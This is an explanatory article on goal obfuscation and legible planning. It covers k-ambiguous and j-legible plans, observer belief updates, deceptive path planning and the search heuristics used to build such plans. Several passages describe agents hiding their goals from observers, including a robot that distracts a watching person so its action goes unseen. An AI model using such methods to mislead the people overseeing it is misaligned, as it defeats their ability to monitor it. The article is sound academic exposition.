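# Goal obfuscation, k-ambiguous plans and their duality with legible planning

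## The actor, the observer and the candidate goals

Goal obfuscation is a problem in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that will achieve a given goal. An agent that obfuscates its goal still reaches it, but chooses its actions so that an observer cannot tell which of several possible goals it has. Legible planning is the opposite problem, in which the agent chooses actions that make its goal clear to the observer. Both require much the same calculation, because the agent must work out what the observer would infer from each possible action.

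The actor is the agent that plans and acts. The observer receives observations of the actor and tries to infer its goal. The observer may be adversarial, such as a pursuer, or cooperative, such as a teammate. It starts with a set of candidate goals, exactly one of which is the true goal. Any other candidate that the actor uses as cover is a decoy goal.

### Planning on a small grid

Most of this work starts from classical planning, in which only the actor's actions change the world and each action has one certain result. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) defines a classical planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts, each true or false, and a state assigns a value to every fact. I is the initial state. The goal G fixes the values of only some facts, so many states may satisfy it. A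 is the set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the actor can take it, and effects that make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state satisfying G, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

In an example grid, the actor starts at (0,0) and can move north, south, east or west, each at cost 1. The candidate goals are A at (-3,6) and B, the true goal, at (3,6). The facts are statements such as "the actor is at (0,0)". Moving east from the start has that fact as its precondition, makes it false and makes "the actor is at (1,0)" true.

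B lies six cells north and three cells east of the start, so the shortest plans take nine moves, six north and three east in any order. There are 84 such plans. A lies six cells north and three cells west of the start, so it also has 84 shortest plans.

The actor's 84 routes all take nine moves, but they reveal its goal at different times. Suppose the observer sees every move and expects the actor to take a shortest route to its goal. If the actor goes north six times, it reaches (0,6), three moves from both A and B. Those six moves begin a shortest route to either goal, so the observer cannot tell which one the actor is heading for until the seventh move. If the actor goes east first, the observer knows immediately that the goal is B, because no shortest route to A contains a move east. On this grid, the actor can therefore hide its goal for six moves or reveal it immediately without taking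 a longer route.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, measure this property of a setting by its worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an actor can take without revealing its goal. For the grid, this number is six when the observer sees every move and the actor may take only shortest routes.

### How an observer infers a goal

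Goal recognition is the observer's side of the problem. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a planning domain, an initial state, a finite set of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The observer must return a ranking of the candidates, or a probability for each. Early recognisers matched the observed actions against a library of known plans. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites Kautz and Allen's 1986 work for this approach. Ramirez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner in 2009 and 2010. They treat a goal as more likely the better the observed actions fit an optimal or near-optimal plan for it.

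For movement on a map the idea reduces to a subtraction. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, take the cost of the cheapest route from the actor's current position n to a goal g, and subtract the cost of the cheapest route from the start s:

costdif(s, g, n) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

The goal with the lowest difference is the most likely one. On the grid, both goals are nine moves from the start, so the nearer goal is the more likely one. Which goal is nearer depends only on whether the actor is east or west of its starting column. At (1,0) the difference is −1 for B and +1 for A, and anywhere on the starting column the goals tie. The cost difference still ranks the goals if the actor goes west and then turns back, whereas an observer who allowed only shortest routes would have to rule out both.

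Goal recognition normally improves as the observer sees more actions. Gusmão and colleagues ran several recognisers on four standard planning domains and counted how often the true goal was among those ranked highest. One recogniser scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has already seen. Landmarks are the actions that any plan for the goal must include. This recogniser succeeded in 45% of problems with 10% of the actions visible and in 99% with all of them visible. Over the same range, the language model GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%, while the older GPT-4o went from 44% to 45%. With 30% of the actions visible, both models did worse than with 10%, at 37% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for GPT-4o. The actors in these benchmarks were not trying to hide anything, whereas an actor that obfuscates its goal tries to prevent recognition from improving.

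Observers also differ in what they assume about the actor. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy of the field, contrasts two models. In one, the observer assigns probabilities to goals using a plan recogniser that expects rational behaviour. In the other, used by Kulkarni and colleagues among others, the observer rules out a goal only if no plan fits both the goal and the observations. After one move east on the grid, the first observer names B as the goal, while the second rules out nothing because the actor could still turn round and walk to A.

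### What the observer sees, and when

So far the observer has seen every move, but in many settings it sees less. A sensor model is a function that maps each action and the resulting state to what the observer receives. Kulkarni and colleagues use a deterministic, many-to-one function, so each pair of action and resulting state produces exactly one observation, but several pairs may produce the same one. Keren and colleagues also allow noise, so one action may emit any of several tokens, and they use a null token for an action the observer does not detect. In their example, a walker turns off the GPS on a phone. The observer must then rely on the phone's position by network cell, which groups neighbouring places together, and cannot tell until late in the walk which goal the walker is heading for.

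With such a sensor, the observer can no longer track the actor's exact state. Instead it keeps a belief state, the set of all world states consistent with everything it has seen. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the observer knows the actor's domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the sensor model, and lacks only the true goal and a direct view of the actions.

Their example is a port. The observer knows the initial inventory, and its informants report when somebody loads a crate onto the ship or when new cargo arrives, but not which crate or what cargo. If the port loads the sensitive crate before taking in new cargo, the observer can work out from the inventory which crate is on the ship, but it cannot if the new cargo comes first. The two plans have the same actions, total cost and effect on the port, and differ only in order.

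The grid can show the same thing. Suppose a camera records every move along the bottom row, while a cruder sensor covers the rows above, distinguishing north from south but recording east and west alike as "sideways". Of the 84 shortest routes to B, 56 begin with a move north. For each of these, the observer records six moves north and three sideways, which could have ended at any of four cells, including A and B. The other 28 begin with a move east, which the camera records. At most two sideways moves then remain, so the actor cannot have ended at A. The 56 routes are therefore 2-ambiguous plans, which leave at least two candidate goals open at the end, and the 28 are 1-legible plans, which leave at most one. All 84 routes are nine moves long. By the measure of Keren and colleagues, the cruder sensor raises the grid's worst case distinctiveness from six to nine, the whole length of the journey.

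The observer's timing matters as much as what it can see. An offline observer receives the observations after the actor has finished and judges once, while an online observer revises its judgement at every step. Going north first does not help against an offline observer who saw everything, since the record ends with the actor standing on B. Masters and Sardina point out that a fully observed path always reveals the real goal by its end. They focus on the online case, with the example of a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn which one before sending an assassin. In such a case, six ambiguous steps out of nine could save the VIP's life.

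Kulkarni and colleagues assume the offline setting, where ambiguity has to come from the observer's sensors. Chakraborti and colleagues concede that obfuscation has more appeal online, because there is little reason to evade a pursuit once the journey is over, but they still find plenty to study offline when the observer's view is noisy or incomplete. An offline guarantee is limited, though, because a plan can leave several goals open at the end and yet point strongly at one of them on the way, and an adversary watching live may act before the plan ends.

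### Hiding the true goal and showing a false one

An actor can keep its goal private in two ways. Dissimulation leaves the observer unsure which goal is true. Simulation makes the observer believe in a false one. Masters and Sardina take the pair from older writing on deception and define it by probabilities. A step dissimulates if some other goal is at least as probable as the true one, and it simulates if some other goal is strictly more probable. Every simulating step therefore hides the truth as well, but a step can hide the truth without suggesting anything false. Goal obfuscation asks only for the hiding. (Chakraborti and colleagues keep the distinction but print the two labels the other way round.)

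Going north on the grid is pure dissimulation. To simulate, the actor can go three cells west and five north, to the cell just below A, then six east and one north to B. By the cost difference, A is ahead for the first ten moves, the goals tie at the eleventh, and B is ahead for the last four. This route takes fifteen moves instead of nine. It fools the observer for longer, but the last tie comes four moves from B, compared with three on the route that goes straight north. Masters and Sardina therefore distinguish deceiving longer from deceiving further.

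People asked to deceive mostly choose simulation. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), six volunteers drew misleading paths for a simple robot character with two or more possible targets. They exaggerated the motion towards a wrong target in 67% of cases and kept the targets ambiguous for as long as possible in only about 5%. Six people is a very small sample, but exaggeration did deceive better than ambiguity when the strategies were then tested on other users. It lost this advantage when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of repeated deception against an observer that learns.

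### Hiding a goal and hiding a plan

Sometimes the observer already knows the goal, and only the actor's plan for reaching it is private. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the plan. Legibility reduces the observer's uncertainty about goals, and goal obfuscation is its inverse. Predictability reduces uncertainty about the plan when the goal is known, and plan obfuscation is its inverse. They separate legibility and predictability from explicability, which measures how close a plan comes to what the observer expects.

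An actor can hide its goal without hiding its route, or the reverse. An actor that has gone north six times has kept its goal private, but an observer who knows that the goal is B can predict that the remaining three moves will all be east. An actor at (2,4), also six moves along, has already revealed that it prefers B, but it still has three shortest routes to B.

For plan obfuscation, Kulkarni and colleagues look for a plan whose observations fit at least ℓ plans for the known goal, every two of which differ by at least a set amount under some distance measure. For plan legibility, they require the observations to fit at least m plans that are all close to one another, so the observer has a good idea of the actions even if it cannot identify them exactly.

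### Origins and uses

In robotics, work on showing a goal preceded work on hiding one. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who expects efficient movement, and found that predictable motion and legible motion can contradict each other. They concluded that robots that work beside people must plan their movements differently. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, then studied a robot that conceals its goal.

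The planning researchers Keren, Gal and Karpas came to the subject from goal recognition design, which asks how to arrange an environment so that an observer can recognise goals early. Their 2016 paper uses the same analysis to help the person being observed. They were motivated by everyday surveillance by traffic cameras, online shops and police who monitor social media, and they hoped that the imperfect sensing of such systems leaves people some room for privacy.

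Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) then put hiding a goal and revealing it into one formal problem. They posted the first version of their paper that February, and the AAAI conference published a revised version in 2019. In the 2018 version they call legibility "exactly opposite" to obfuscation, and they use one search algorithm for both, with a different goal test and heuristic for each. They intend obfuscated plans for military uses such as mission planning and reconnaissance, where an adversary could use what it learns to interfere. They also cite an attack in which an eavesdropper recovers a password from the timing of keystrokes. For legible plans, they describe a robot that can build either a chair or a table. Both have legs, so a robot building a chair should pick up the seat or the back first if it wants its human teammate to know which one it is building.

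## k-ambiguous and j-legible plans

Kulkarni and colleagues call their joint formulation of hiding and showing a goal the controlled observability planning problem. The actor cannot change the observer's sensors, but it knows how they work and can choose its actions accordingly. The problem has four parts, written ⟨D, G, Ω, O⟩:

- D is the planning domain: the facts, the actions and the initial state.
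- G is the set of n candidate goals, one of which is the true goal.
- Ω is the set of observation symbols that the observer may receive.
- O is the sensor model, a many-to-one function from pairs of an action and the resulting state to symbols in Ω.

The observer knows all four parts, but not which candidate is the true goal. The actor always knows exactly which state it is in.

### How the observer updates its belief

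The observer's initial belief contains every state that would look the same to it at the outset as the real one. When a symbol o arrives, the observer replaces its belief b with a new belief b′:

b′ = { s′ : some action a leads from some state s in b to s′, and O(a, s′) = o }

The observer takes every state that was possible before, considers every action the actor could take there, and keeps the outcomes that would have produced the symbol it received.

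Planning with sensing uses a similar update for an agent that is unsure of its own state. In the standard model, which *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) reviews, the agent knows which action it took, so it works out the results of that action and discards those that do not fit the new observation. An outside observer does not know which action the agent took and has to consider every possible action. In both cases the belief is a set of states without probabilities.

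Suppose the grid extends in every direction and the observer knows that the actor starts at (0,0). The observer's sensor reports "vertical" for a move north or south and "horizontal" for a move east or west. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the adversary this sensor in one of its test domains. If the actor moves north, the observer's belief becomes {(0,1), (0,−1)}. A move east then expands the belief to the four cells (±1, ±1), and another move north expands it to six cells. After v vertical and h horizontal moves, in any order, the belief contains (v + 1)(h + 1) cells.

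A nine-move plan to B = (3,6) has six vertical and three horizontal moves. The observer's final belief therefore contains 4 × 7 = 28 cells, where x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 and y is an even number from −6 to 6. These cells include both B and A = (−3,6).

### Two bounds on one count

Let N be the number of candidate goals that hold in at least one state of the observer's final belief. A plan that reaches the true goal is k-ambiguous if N ≥ k, and j-legible if N ≤ j. Kulkarni and colleagues call the other candidates decoys, or confounding goals in the cooperative case. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) makes the link between ambiguity and legibility explicit with a legibility score that is inversely proportional to N.

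The belief always contains the actor's real state, so the true goal always counts and N is at least 1. Every plan that reaches the true goal is therefore 1-ambiguous, and it is also n-legible. A plan with N = 2 is both 2-ambiguous and 2-legible. A plan that is not k-ambiguous is (k − 1)-legible, so if no plan for a problem is 3-ambiguous, every plan is 2-legible.

It is easier to verify that a plan is k-ambiguous than that it is j-legible. Showing k-ambiguity only requires finding k − 1 other plans that would have produced the same observations, each ending at a different decoy. Showing j-legibility requires proving that, for at least n − j of the goals, no plan reaching that goal would have produced those observations.

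N counts goals, not states. In 2018, Kulkarni and colleagues defined N as the size of the overlap between the final belief and the set of goals, which makes sense only if each goal is a single state. Their 2019 definition allows many states to satisfy the same goal, and counts that goal once however many of those states are in the belief. A large belief can therefore leave only one goal possible. On the grid, an actor that wastes two horizontal moves on its way to B enlarges the final belief from 28 cells to 42, but N stays at 2.

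### What the sensor settles on the grid

With the vertical-or-horizontal sensor, every plan to B is 2-ambiguous. Swapping east and west in every move of such a plan produces a plan that ends at A and gives the observer exactly the same symbols. No plan to B is therefore 1-legible, and the actor could not reveal its goal to a friend observing through this sensor.

We now add a third candidate, C = (0,−9), also nine moves from the start. An actor that ends at C has moved east and west equally often, so it has made an even number of horizontal moves, while an actor that ends at A or B has made an odd number. The observer can count the "horizontal" symbols, so no sequence of observations that fits C also fits A or B. No plan to B is therefore 3-ambiguous. If C were the true goal, every plan to it would be 1-legible and the actor could not hide it.

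A change of sensor changes these results. The table shows what the observer can conclude from a nine-move plan to B under three sensors.

| What the sensor reports | Cells in the final belief | Candidate goals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of each move | 1 | B |
| "Vertical" or "horizontal" | 28 | A, B |
| Only that a move took place | 100 | A, B, C |

For each of these sensors, all 84 nine-move plans give the same result. The actor can therefore ignore the observer when choosing among them, because whether its goal stays hidden depends only on the sensor. Sreedharan and colleagues point out more generally that fine-grained observations can make obfuscation infeasible.

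### What the actor can change

In the port example, where the observer hears of loadings and arrivals but not which crates they involve, the actor does have a choice. Suppose the port starts with one red crate, one more crate of unknown colour will arrive, and the candidate goals are to have a red, a blue or a green crate on the ship. If the port loads first, the observer knows that it loaded the red crate, because no other crate was there. The new crate's colour is unknown, so the final belief contains three states, but the red crate is on the ship in all three. N is therefore 1 and the plan is 1-legible.

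If the new crate arrives first, the observer does not know which crates the port could choose from when it loaded the ship. The final belief contains five states: red on the ship with a red, blue or green crate left behind, blue on the ship with red left behind, and green on the ship with red left behind. N is 3 and the plan is 3-ambiguous. Both plans have the same cost. The order matters because what the observer learns from the report "something was loaded" depends on what it already believes.

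In other problems, the actor needs extra actions to make its plan ambiguous. The 2018 version has an example with a single tower of four blocks, numbered here 1 to 4 from the top. The sensor shows whether the actor unstacks, stacks, picks up or puts down a block, but not which block. The true goal is to have block 3 on block 1, and the decoys are 1 on 2 and 4 on 2. The shortest plan takes six actions: unstack 1 and put it down, unstack 2 and put it down, then unstack 3 and stack it on 1. The observer can identify every action except the last, because only one block could be unstacked at each step. Block 3 must have ended up on 1, 2 or 4, and each of these rules out both decoys, so the shortest plan is already 1-legible.

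Kulkarni and colleagues' planner found a 3-ambiguous plan of twelve actions for this problem. After the first six, the actor picks up block 2 and puts it back, picks up block 4 and puts it back, then picks up block 2 and stacks it on block 4. Kulkarni and colleagues call such additions "time-wasting" actions. The four actions that pick up a block and put it straight back are not needed even to hide the goal. If the actor stacks block 2 on block 4 right after the first six actions, the observer sees a pick-up and a stack. For all the observer knows, the actor has put block 4 on block 2, or has put block 3 on block 4 and then block 1 on block 2. This plan takes eight actions and is also 3-ambiguous. The definition does not limit a plan's length, so both plans satisfy it, and finding a short one is left to the search algorithm.

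An actor can also influence the observer's attention. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated this with a Fetch robot that adds an ingredient to a cup while a person watches. The candidate goals are sugar or salt in the cup, and the true goal is sugar. To hide it, the robot asks the person to stir, which distracts them, and then picks up and pours from an unlabelled container. The person notices only that the robot picked up some ingredient, so the plan is 2-ambiguous. To show its goal, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar, which gets their attention. They then see the robot pick up sugar, so the plan is 1-legible. Each plan has three actions. The sensor model stays the same throughout, but it depends on the state, which includes whether the person is paying attention.

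### Possible goals and plausible goals

A candidate goal counts towards N if any plan that reaches it fits the observations, however wasteful the plan. Suppose we add a goal X at (1,0), one cell east of the start, to the candidates A and B on the grid. X is among the 28 cells of the final belief, so with the vertical-or-horizontal sensor every nine-move plan to B is now 3-ambiguous. This holds even though the observer has counted nine moves and an actor could have reached X in one.

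Most goal recognisers would take that into account. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, model an observer who scores each goal g by a ratio:

R(g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g ÷ cost of the cheapest plan for g that contains the observed actions

The ratio is 1 if the observed actions were an efficient way to pursue g, and it falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. The observer then gives each goal a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(R/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the more the observer favours goals that the observed actions pursue efficiently. After nine moves, R is 9/9 for A and for B, and 1/9 for X. With equal priors and τ = 1, the observer gives A and B about 41% each and X 17%. With τ = 0.2, X falls to 0.6% and A and B share the rest equally, so the observer has only two serious candidates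 even though the plan is 3-ambiguous by the definition.

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that goal recognisers of this kind cannot rank the goals accurately in their setting, for two reasons. Their framework does not restrict the actor to optimal plans, so the actor may be taking a wasteful route. Existing recognisers also assume that each observation identifies one action or state, whereas here many actions produce the same symbol. Every goal in the final belief has a valid plan that fits all the observations, and they think this would mislead the recognisers.

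The point about shared symbols matters less than it did in 2019, because the recogniser of Persiani and Hellström can leave part of an action unspecified. It could accept "a horizontal move" as an observation without knowing the direction. On the grid the calculation is simple in any case, since every move has cost 1 and produces one symbol. The number of symbols therefore gives the length of the journey whatever the goal was, and only each goal's distance from the start is left to compare.

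Kulkarni and colleagues' argument is stronger for wasteful plans, though this depends on the recogniser. If the actor wandered for 45 moves before stopping at B, the ratios would be 9/45 for A and B and 1/45 for X. With τ = 0.2, the observer would then give X a probability of 17% instead of 0.6%. Wandering can make an implausible decoy more plausible, but here the actor has to travel five times as far. Against recognisers that subtract the two costs, as Masters and Sardina do, the actor gains nothing by wandering, because its journey is always eight moves more wasteful as a way to X than as a way to B. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes both kinds of recogniser and a proposal to drop a goal once the observations stray too far from optimal behaviour for it. An observer following that proposal could discard X entirely.

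*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) takes a middle position on which goals should count. It allows for suboptimal actors, and counts a goal as correct if some plan for that goal fits the observations and is no more wasteful than the actor's real plan is for its real goal. For a nine-move journey to B, the correct goals are A and B but not X.

A different assumption about the actor can reverse the observer's ranking of the goals. Of the 512 nine-move walks that fit six "vertical" and three "horizontal" symbols, one ends at A, one at B and 60 at X. An observer who thought the actor was wandering at random would consider X sixty times as likely as B. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid choosing between such observers by counting the possible goals without ranking them. The actor's guarantee is therefore weak against an observer who has good reason to expect efficiency.

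The actor can close most of this gap by choosing its decoys well. A and B are equally far from the start, and every plan to one has a mirror image to the other, so a recogniser that compares plan costs scores them equally if their priors are equal. X is a poor decoy because it is much closer. To turn k into a probability, Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the candidate goals are equally probable, and conclude that the observer can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/k. With A, B and X as candidates and k = 3, the bound would be one third, but the efficiency-minded observer with τ = 0.2 picks the true goal almost half the time.

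The gap has the opposite effect on legibility, where it makes the definition too strict. Suppose the only candidate goals are B and X. Every plan to B leaves X possible, so none is 1-legible. Yet after nine moves an observer with τ = 0.2 is almost 99% sure that the goal is B, and a human teammate would probably draw the same conclusion. Persiani and Hellström define legibility by how close the observer's probabilities come to certainty about the true goal, so the same plan is highly legible by their definition.

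If a goal is still possible after the last observation, it was possible at every earlier step, because a plan that fits all the observations also fits the first few. A k-ambiguous plan therefore keeps the same k goals possible from start to finish, and an observer who only rules out impossible goals gains nothing by watching live. An observer who ranks goals by efficiency may still favour the true goal for part of the way. Chakraborti and colleagues treat the privacy-preserving plans of Keren and colleagues as a special case of k-ambiguity with k = 2, but with an observer who expects optimal behaviour.

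### When the observer already knows the goal

If the set of candidate goals has only one member, N is always 1 and the only thing left to hide or show is the plan. Kulkarni and colleagues then look at the belief plan set, which contains every plan that fits the observer's sequence of beliefs. They need to know how much these plans differ, and the measure they use in their experiments is action distance:

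distance(p₁, p₂) = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) ÷ (number of actions in either plan)

The distance is 0 if the two plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The 2018 version includes two alternative distances. One applies the same formula to causal links, where one action makes a fact true and the next action needs it. The other averages the differences between the two plans' states at each step, counting each extra step in the longer plan as a complete difference.

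A plan is ℓ-diverse if its belief plan set contains at least ℓ plans, every two at least a distance d apart. It is m-similar if the set contains at least m plans, every two at most d apart. Both ℓ and m must be at least 2. Kulkarni and colleagues set both to 3 in their 2019 experiments, with d = 0.25 for diversity and d = 0.5 for similarity. Their definitions also require every plan in the set to reach the goal, which would rarely hold with a coarse sensor. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the method as tracking the plans that fit the observations and reach the goal. The examples below follow that reading.

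Suppose the observer knows the goal is B but can sense only that a move took place. After nine moves, all 84 shortest routes are possible. An action on the grid is a move from one particular cell to the next, so two routes that differ by a single cell share seven of their nine moves. Their distance is 1 − 7/11, or about 0.36. The route that makes all its north moves first and the route that makes all its east moves first share no moves, so their distance is 1. Even the closest routes are more than 0.25 apart, so each of the 84 plans is ℓ-diverse for any ℓ up to 84.

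With the vertical-or-horizontal sensor, an observer who knows the goal can work out nine-move routes exactly, because every vertical move must have been north and every horizontal move east. The same routes are 2-ambiguous for an observer who does not know the goal.

Now suppose the actor makes five horizontal moves and then six vertical ones. One of the horizontal moves must have been west, but the observer cannot tell which. This leaves five possible routes, at distances between 0.18 and 0.31, so the plan is m-similar for any m up to 5. The observer is unsure only about a detour near the start.

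These examples also show oddities in the definitions. The nine-move route that the observer can reconstruct completely is not m-similar, because only one plan fits the observations and the definition requires at least two. Diversity depends on the closest pair of plans, so additional candidate plans can reduce it. If the 84 routes are compared by their states instead of their actions, two routes that differ by one cell are only 1/9 (0.11) apart. With d = 0.25, these plans are no longer ℓ-diverse, although the observer knows no more than before.

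The definitions for a known goal are also not opposites in the way that k-ambiguity and j-legibility are. Both set a minimum number of plans and differ only in whether the plans must be far apart or close together. A plan meets both experimental standards if its observation sequence leaves three plans possible and every two are 0.4 apart.

In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot at a disaster site has to fetch a medkit and treat a victim, and the observer can tell only how many steps it has taken. There are two medkits. Only two paths, both short, lead to the first, while many longer paths lead to the second. The robot fetches the first if it wants its team to know what it is doing, and the second if it wants to hide its route from an adversary.

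### Measuring goals by more than their number

The terms k-ambiguous and ℓ-diverse come from database privacy. Kulkarni and colleagues credit Sweeney's k-anonymity (2002), which requires each person's record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, and the ℓ-diversity of Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2006). ℓ-diversity addresses a weakness in k-anonymity. If all k people in a group have the same illness, an intruder learns the illness without knowing which record belongs to whom.

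Counting goals has a similar weakness because it ignores how far apart they are. After a nine-move journey to B = (3,6), an observer with the vertical-or-horizontal sensor cannot rule out A or the cell (1,6). An actor whose candidate goals are B and either of these cells therefore has a 2-ambiguous plan. But (1,6) is only two cells from B, so a pursuer could wait at (2,6), one move from each. A is six cells from B, so no single position is that close to both.

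Kulkarni and colleagues note that the number of possible goals is the simplest measure of goal diversity, and that their definitions work equally well with other measures. A k-ambiguous plan then becomes one that is at least k goal-diverse, and a j-legible plan one that is at most j goal-diverse. They leave the choice of measure open. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest applying the ideas of ℓ-diverse and m-similar plans to goals as well, so that the possible goals would have to be far apart when the actor is hiding its goal and close together when it is revealing it. They also propose a measure that reflects the observer's preferences, since in surveillance some goals matter more to the observer and are more important for the actor to hide.

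A measure could also give less weight to implausible goals. A common choice is the exponential of the entropy of the goal probabilities, which gives the equivalent number of equally likely goals. For the candidates A, B and X and an observer with τ = 0.2, it is about 2.1, while the plain count is 3.

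## Computing ambiguous and legible plans

An ordinary planner can discard a second route to a state it has already reached, because how the actor got there does not affect what it can do next. A planner that hides or shows a goal cannot always do this, since two routes to the same state may leave the observer with different beliefs. In the port example, the observer's belief depends on whether the ship is loaded before or after the new crate arrives. The planner therefore has to search over pairs of the actor's state and the observer's belief. With f facts there are up to 2^f states and, since a belief is a set of states, up to 2^(2^f) possible beliefs.

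### The search

Kulkarni and colleagues reduce this search space by comparing only part of each belief. In their AAAI 2019 algorithm, a node of the search has a label of Δ states: the actor's true state and Δ − 1 other states from the observer's belief. The planner also stores the full belief with each node, but uses only the label to recognise duplicates. Δ starts at 1, and the search runs as follows:

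1. Take the node with the lowest heuristic value from the open list, which holds the nodes still to explore. The heuristic value estimates how far the node is from a solution. If the node's label does not have Δ states, set the node aside.
2. Add the label to the closed list, so that the planner does not explore it again.
3. Apply the goal test to the node. If it passes, return the plan and its observations.
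4. Otherwise, for every action the actor could take, work out the new state, the symbol the observer receives and the observer's new belief. Add the resulting node to the open list unless its label is closed.
5. When the open list is empty, raise Δ by one, bring back the nodes set aside and continue.

The port example shows why Δ has to grow. Suppose the ship holds one crate, the only actions are loading a crate and taking one in, and the planner must find a 3-ambiguous plan for the red crate. At Δ = 1, the final state has the same label whichever route led to it. If the planner completes the load-first route before the arrival-first route, it finds only one possible goal in the belief, rejects the node and closes its label. It then discards the arrival-first route as a duplicate, although that route is a solution. At Δ = 2, the label includes a second state from the belief. The state with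 the blue crate on the ship and the red one left behind is in the belief only if the new crate arrived before loading. When the label includes this state, the planner no longer treats the arrival-first route as a duplicate.

Δ can rise to the total number of states, at which point a label can hold a whole belief. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore conclude that the algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists. Their printed pseudocode does not quite guarantee this, because at Δ = 1 every new label has one state, so the planner sets no nodes aside and has nothing to search at Δ = 2. In the accompanying text, the planner builds larger labels from the full beliefs it has stored. In the 2018 version, it instead restarts from the initial state each time Δ rises.

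The goal test applies the definitions of k-ambiguous and j-legible plans to the full belief, except that for ambiguity the planner fixes in advance which k − 1 decoys must remain possible. (In the AAAI version the planner works towards a randomly chosen one of the k goals, as protection against replay attacks.)

The planner chooses the k − 1 decoys at random. With five candidate goals and k = 3, there are six possible pairs of decoys. If no plan works for one pair, the planner tries the next, and if every pair fails, it can lower k. It can only confirm that a pair fails by exhausting the search, so a failure can take much longer than a success. On the grid with goals A, B and C = (0,−9), where the sensor reports only "vertical" or "horizontal", no plan is 3-ambiguous. The planner would have to establish this before lowering k to 2 and using A as the decoy for B.

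In 2018 Kulkarni and colleagues also allowed "pretend" actions, which send the observer a symbol without changing anything. Such actions would make 3-ambiguity possible on the grid. The actor makes its nine moves to B and pretends to make three more vertical ones, so the observer records nine vertical and three horizontal moves. An actor that went nine cells south to C and pretended to make three horizontal moves would produce the same record. Because the observer knows the domain, it has to allow for pretend moves, so all three goals remain possible after the twelve-step plan.

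### The two heuristics

For ambiguity, Kulkarni and colleagues add two estimates:

h = (distance from the actor's state to its goal) + (distance from the belief to the other k − 1 goals)

The planner explores nodes with low values first, so a term with a plus sign draws the search towards a goal. The first term brings the actor to its own goal, and the second brings the observer's belief to the decoys. The second term's value is the distance to the farthest decoy, so the planner cannot lower it by approaching only the easiest one. In the 2018 version, the distance from a belief to a goal is the distance from the state in the belief nearest to that goal.

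For legibility, they divide the other candidates into j − 1 that may remain possible and n − j that the observer must be able to exclude:

h = (distance from the actor's state to its goal) + (distance from the belief to the j − 1 allowed goals) − (distance from the belief to the n − j excluded goals)

The minus sign makes a node more attractive the farther the belief is from the excluded goals. The plus sign on the allowed goals is harder to justify, because it steers the search towards plans that leave j goals possible, even though a plan that leaves fewer possible also passes the test. With j = 1 there are no allowed goals, so this term disappears.

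The grid with a camera on the bottom row and a cruder sensor above it illustrates the two heuristics when A and B are the only candidate goals. Whether the actor first moves north or east, it is then eight moves from B. The observer's belief is eight moves from A after a move north and ten after a move east.

| Opening move | Distance to B | Distance to A | Ambiguity (sum) | Legibility (difference) |
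|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| East | 8 | 10 | 18 | −2 |

The ambiguity heuristic prefers north, which keeps A possible, and the legibility heuristic prefers east, which rules A out for every nine-move route.

However, the legibility heuristic stops being useful once the actor reaches (3,0), where its value is 6 − 12 = −6. If the actor goes north from there, each move brings it one step closer to B but also brings the belief one step closer to A, so the value is still −6 at B. It is also −6 at (10,0), seven cells too far east. The heuristic therefore does not register going north as progress. The ambiguity heuristic has no such flat region on this grid. After the opening move north, it falls by two with every move along a shortest route and reaches zero at B.

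On larger problems, the planner estimates these distances by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest greedy best-first search, which always explores the node with the lowest estimate and ignores how many actions the plan already contains. This search can return needlessly long plans, such as the twelve-action plan for the four blocks, where eight actions would be enough.

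The same algorithm handles problems in which the observer already knows the goal. To find an ℓ-diverse plan, the planner takes the estimated distance to the goal and subtracts the smallest distance between any two plans that fit the observations. To find an m-similar plan, it adds the largest such distance instead. On the grid, every action costs 1 while plan distances lie between 0 and 1, so the plan distance mostly just breaks ties between nodes with the same estimated distance to the goal. The 2018 version put plan distance first and progress towards the goal last.

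### How hard the problem is

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a controlled observability problem has a plan is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within that limit. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, as Rintanen (2004) notes in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, so memory that grows polynomially is enough.

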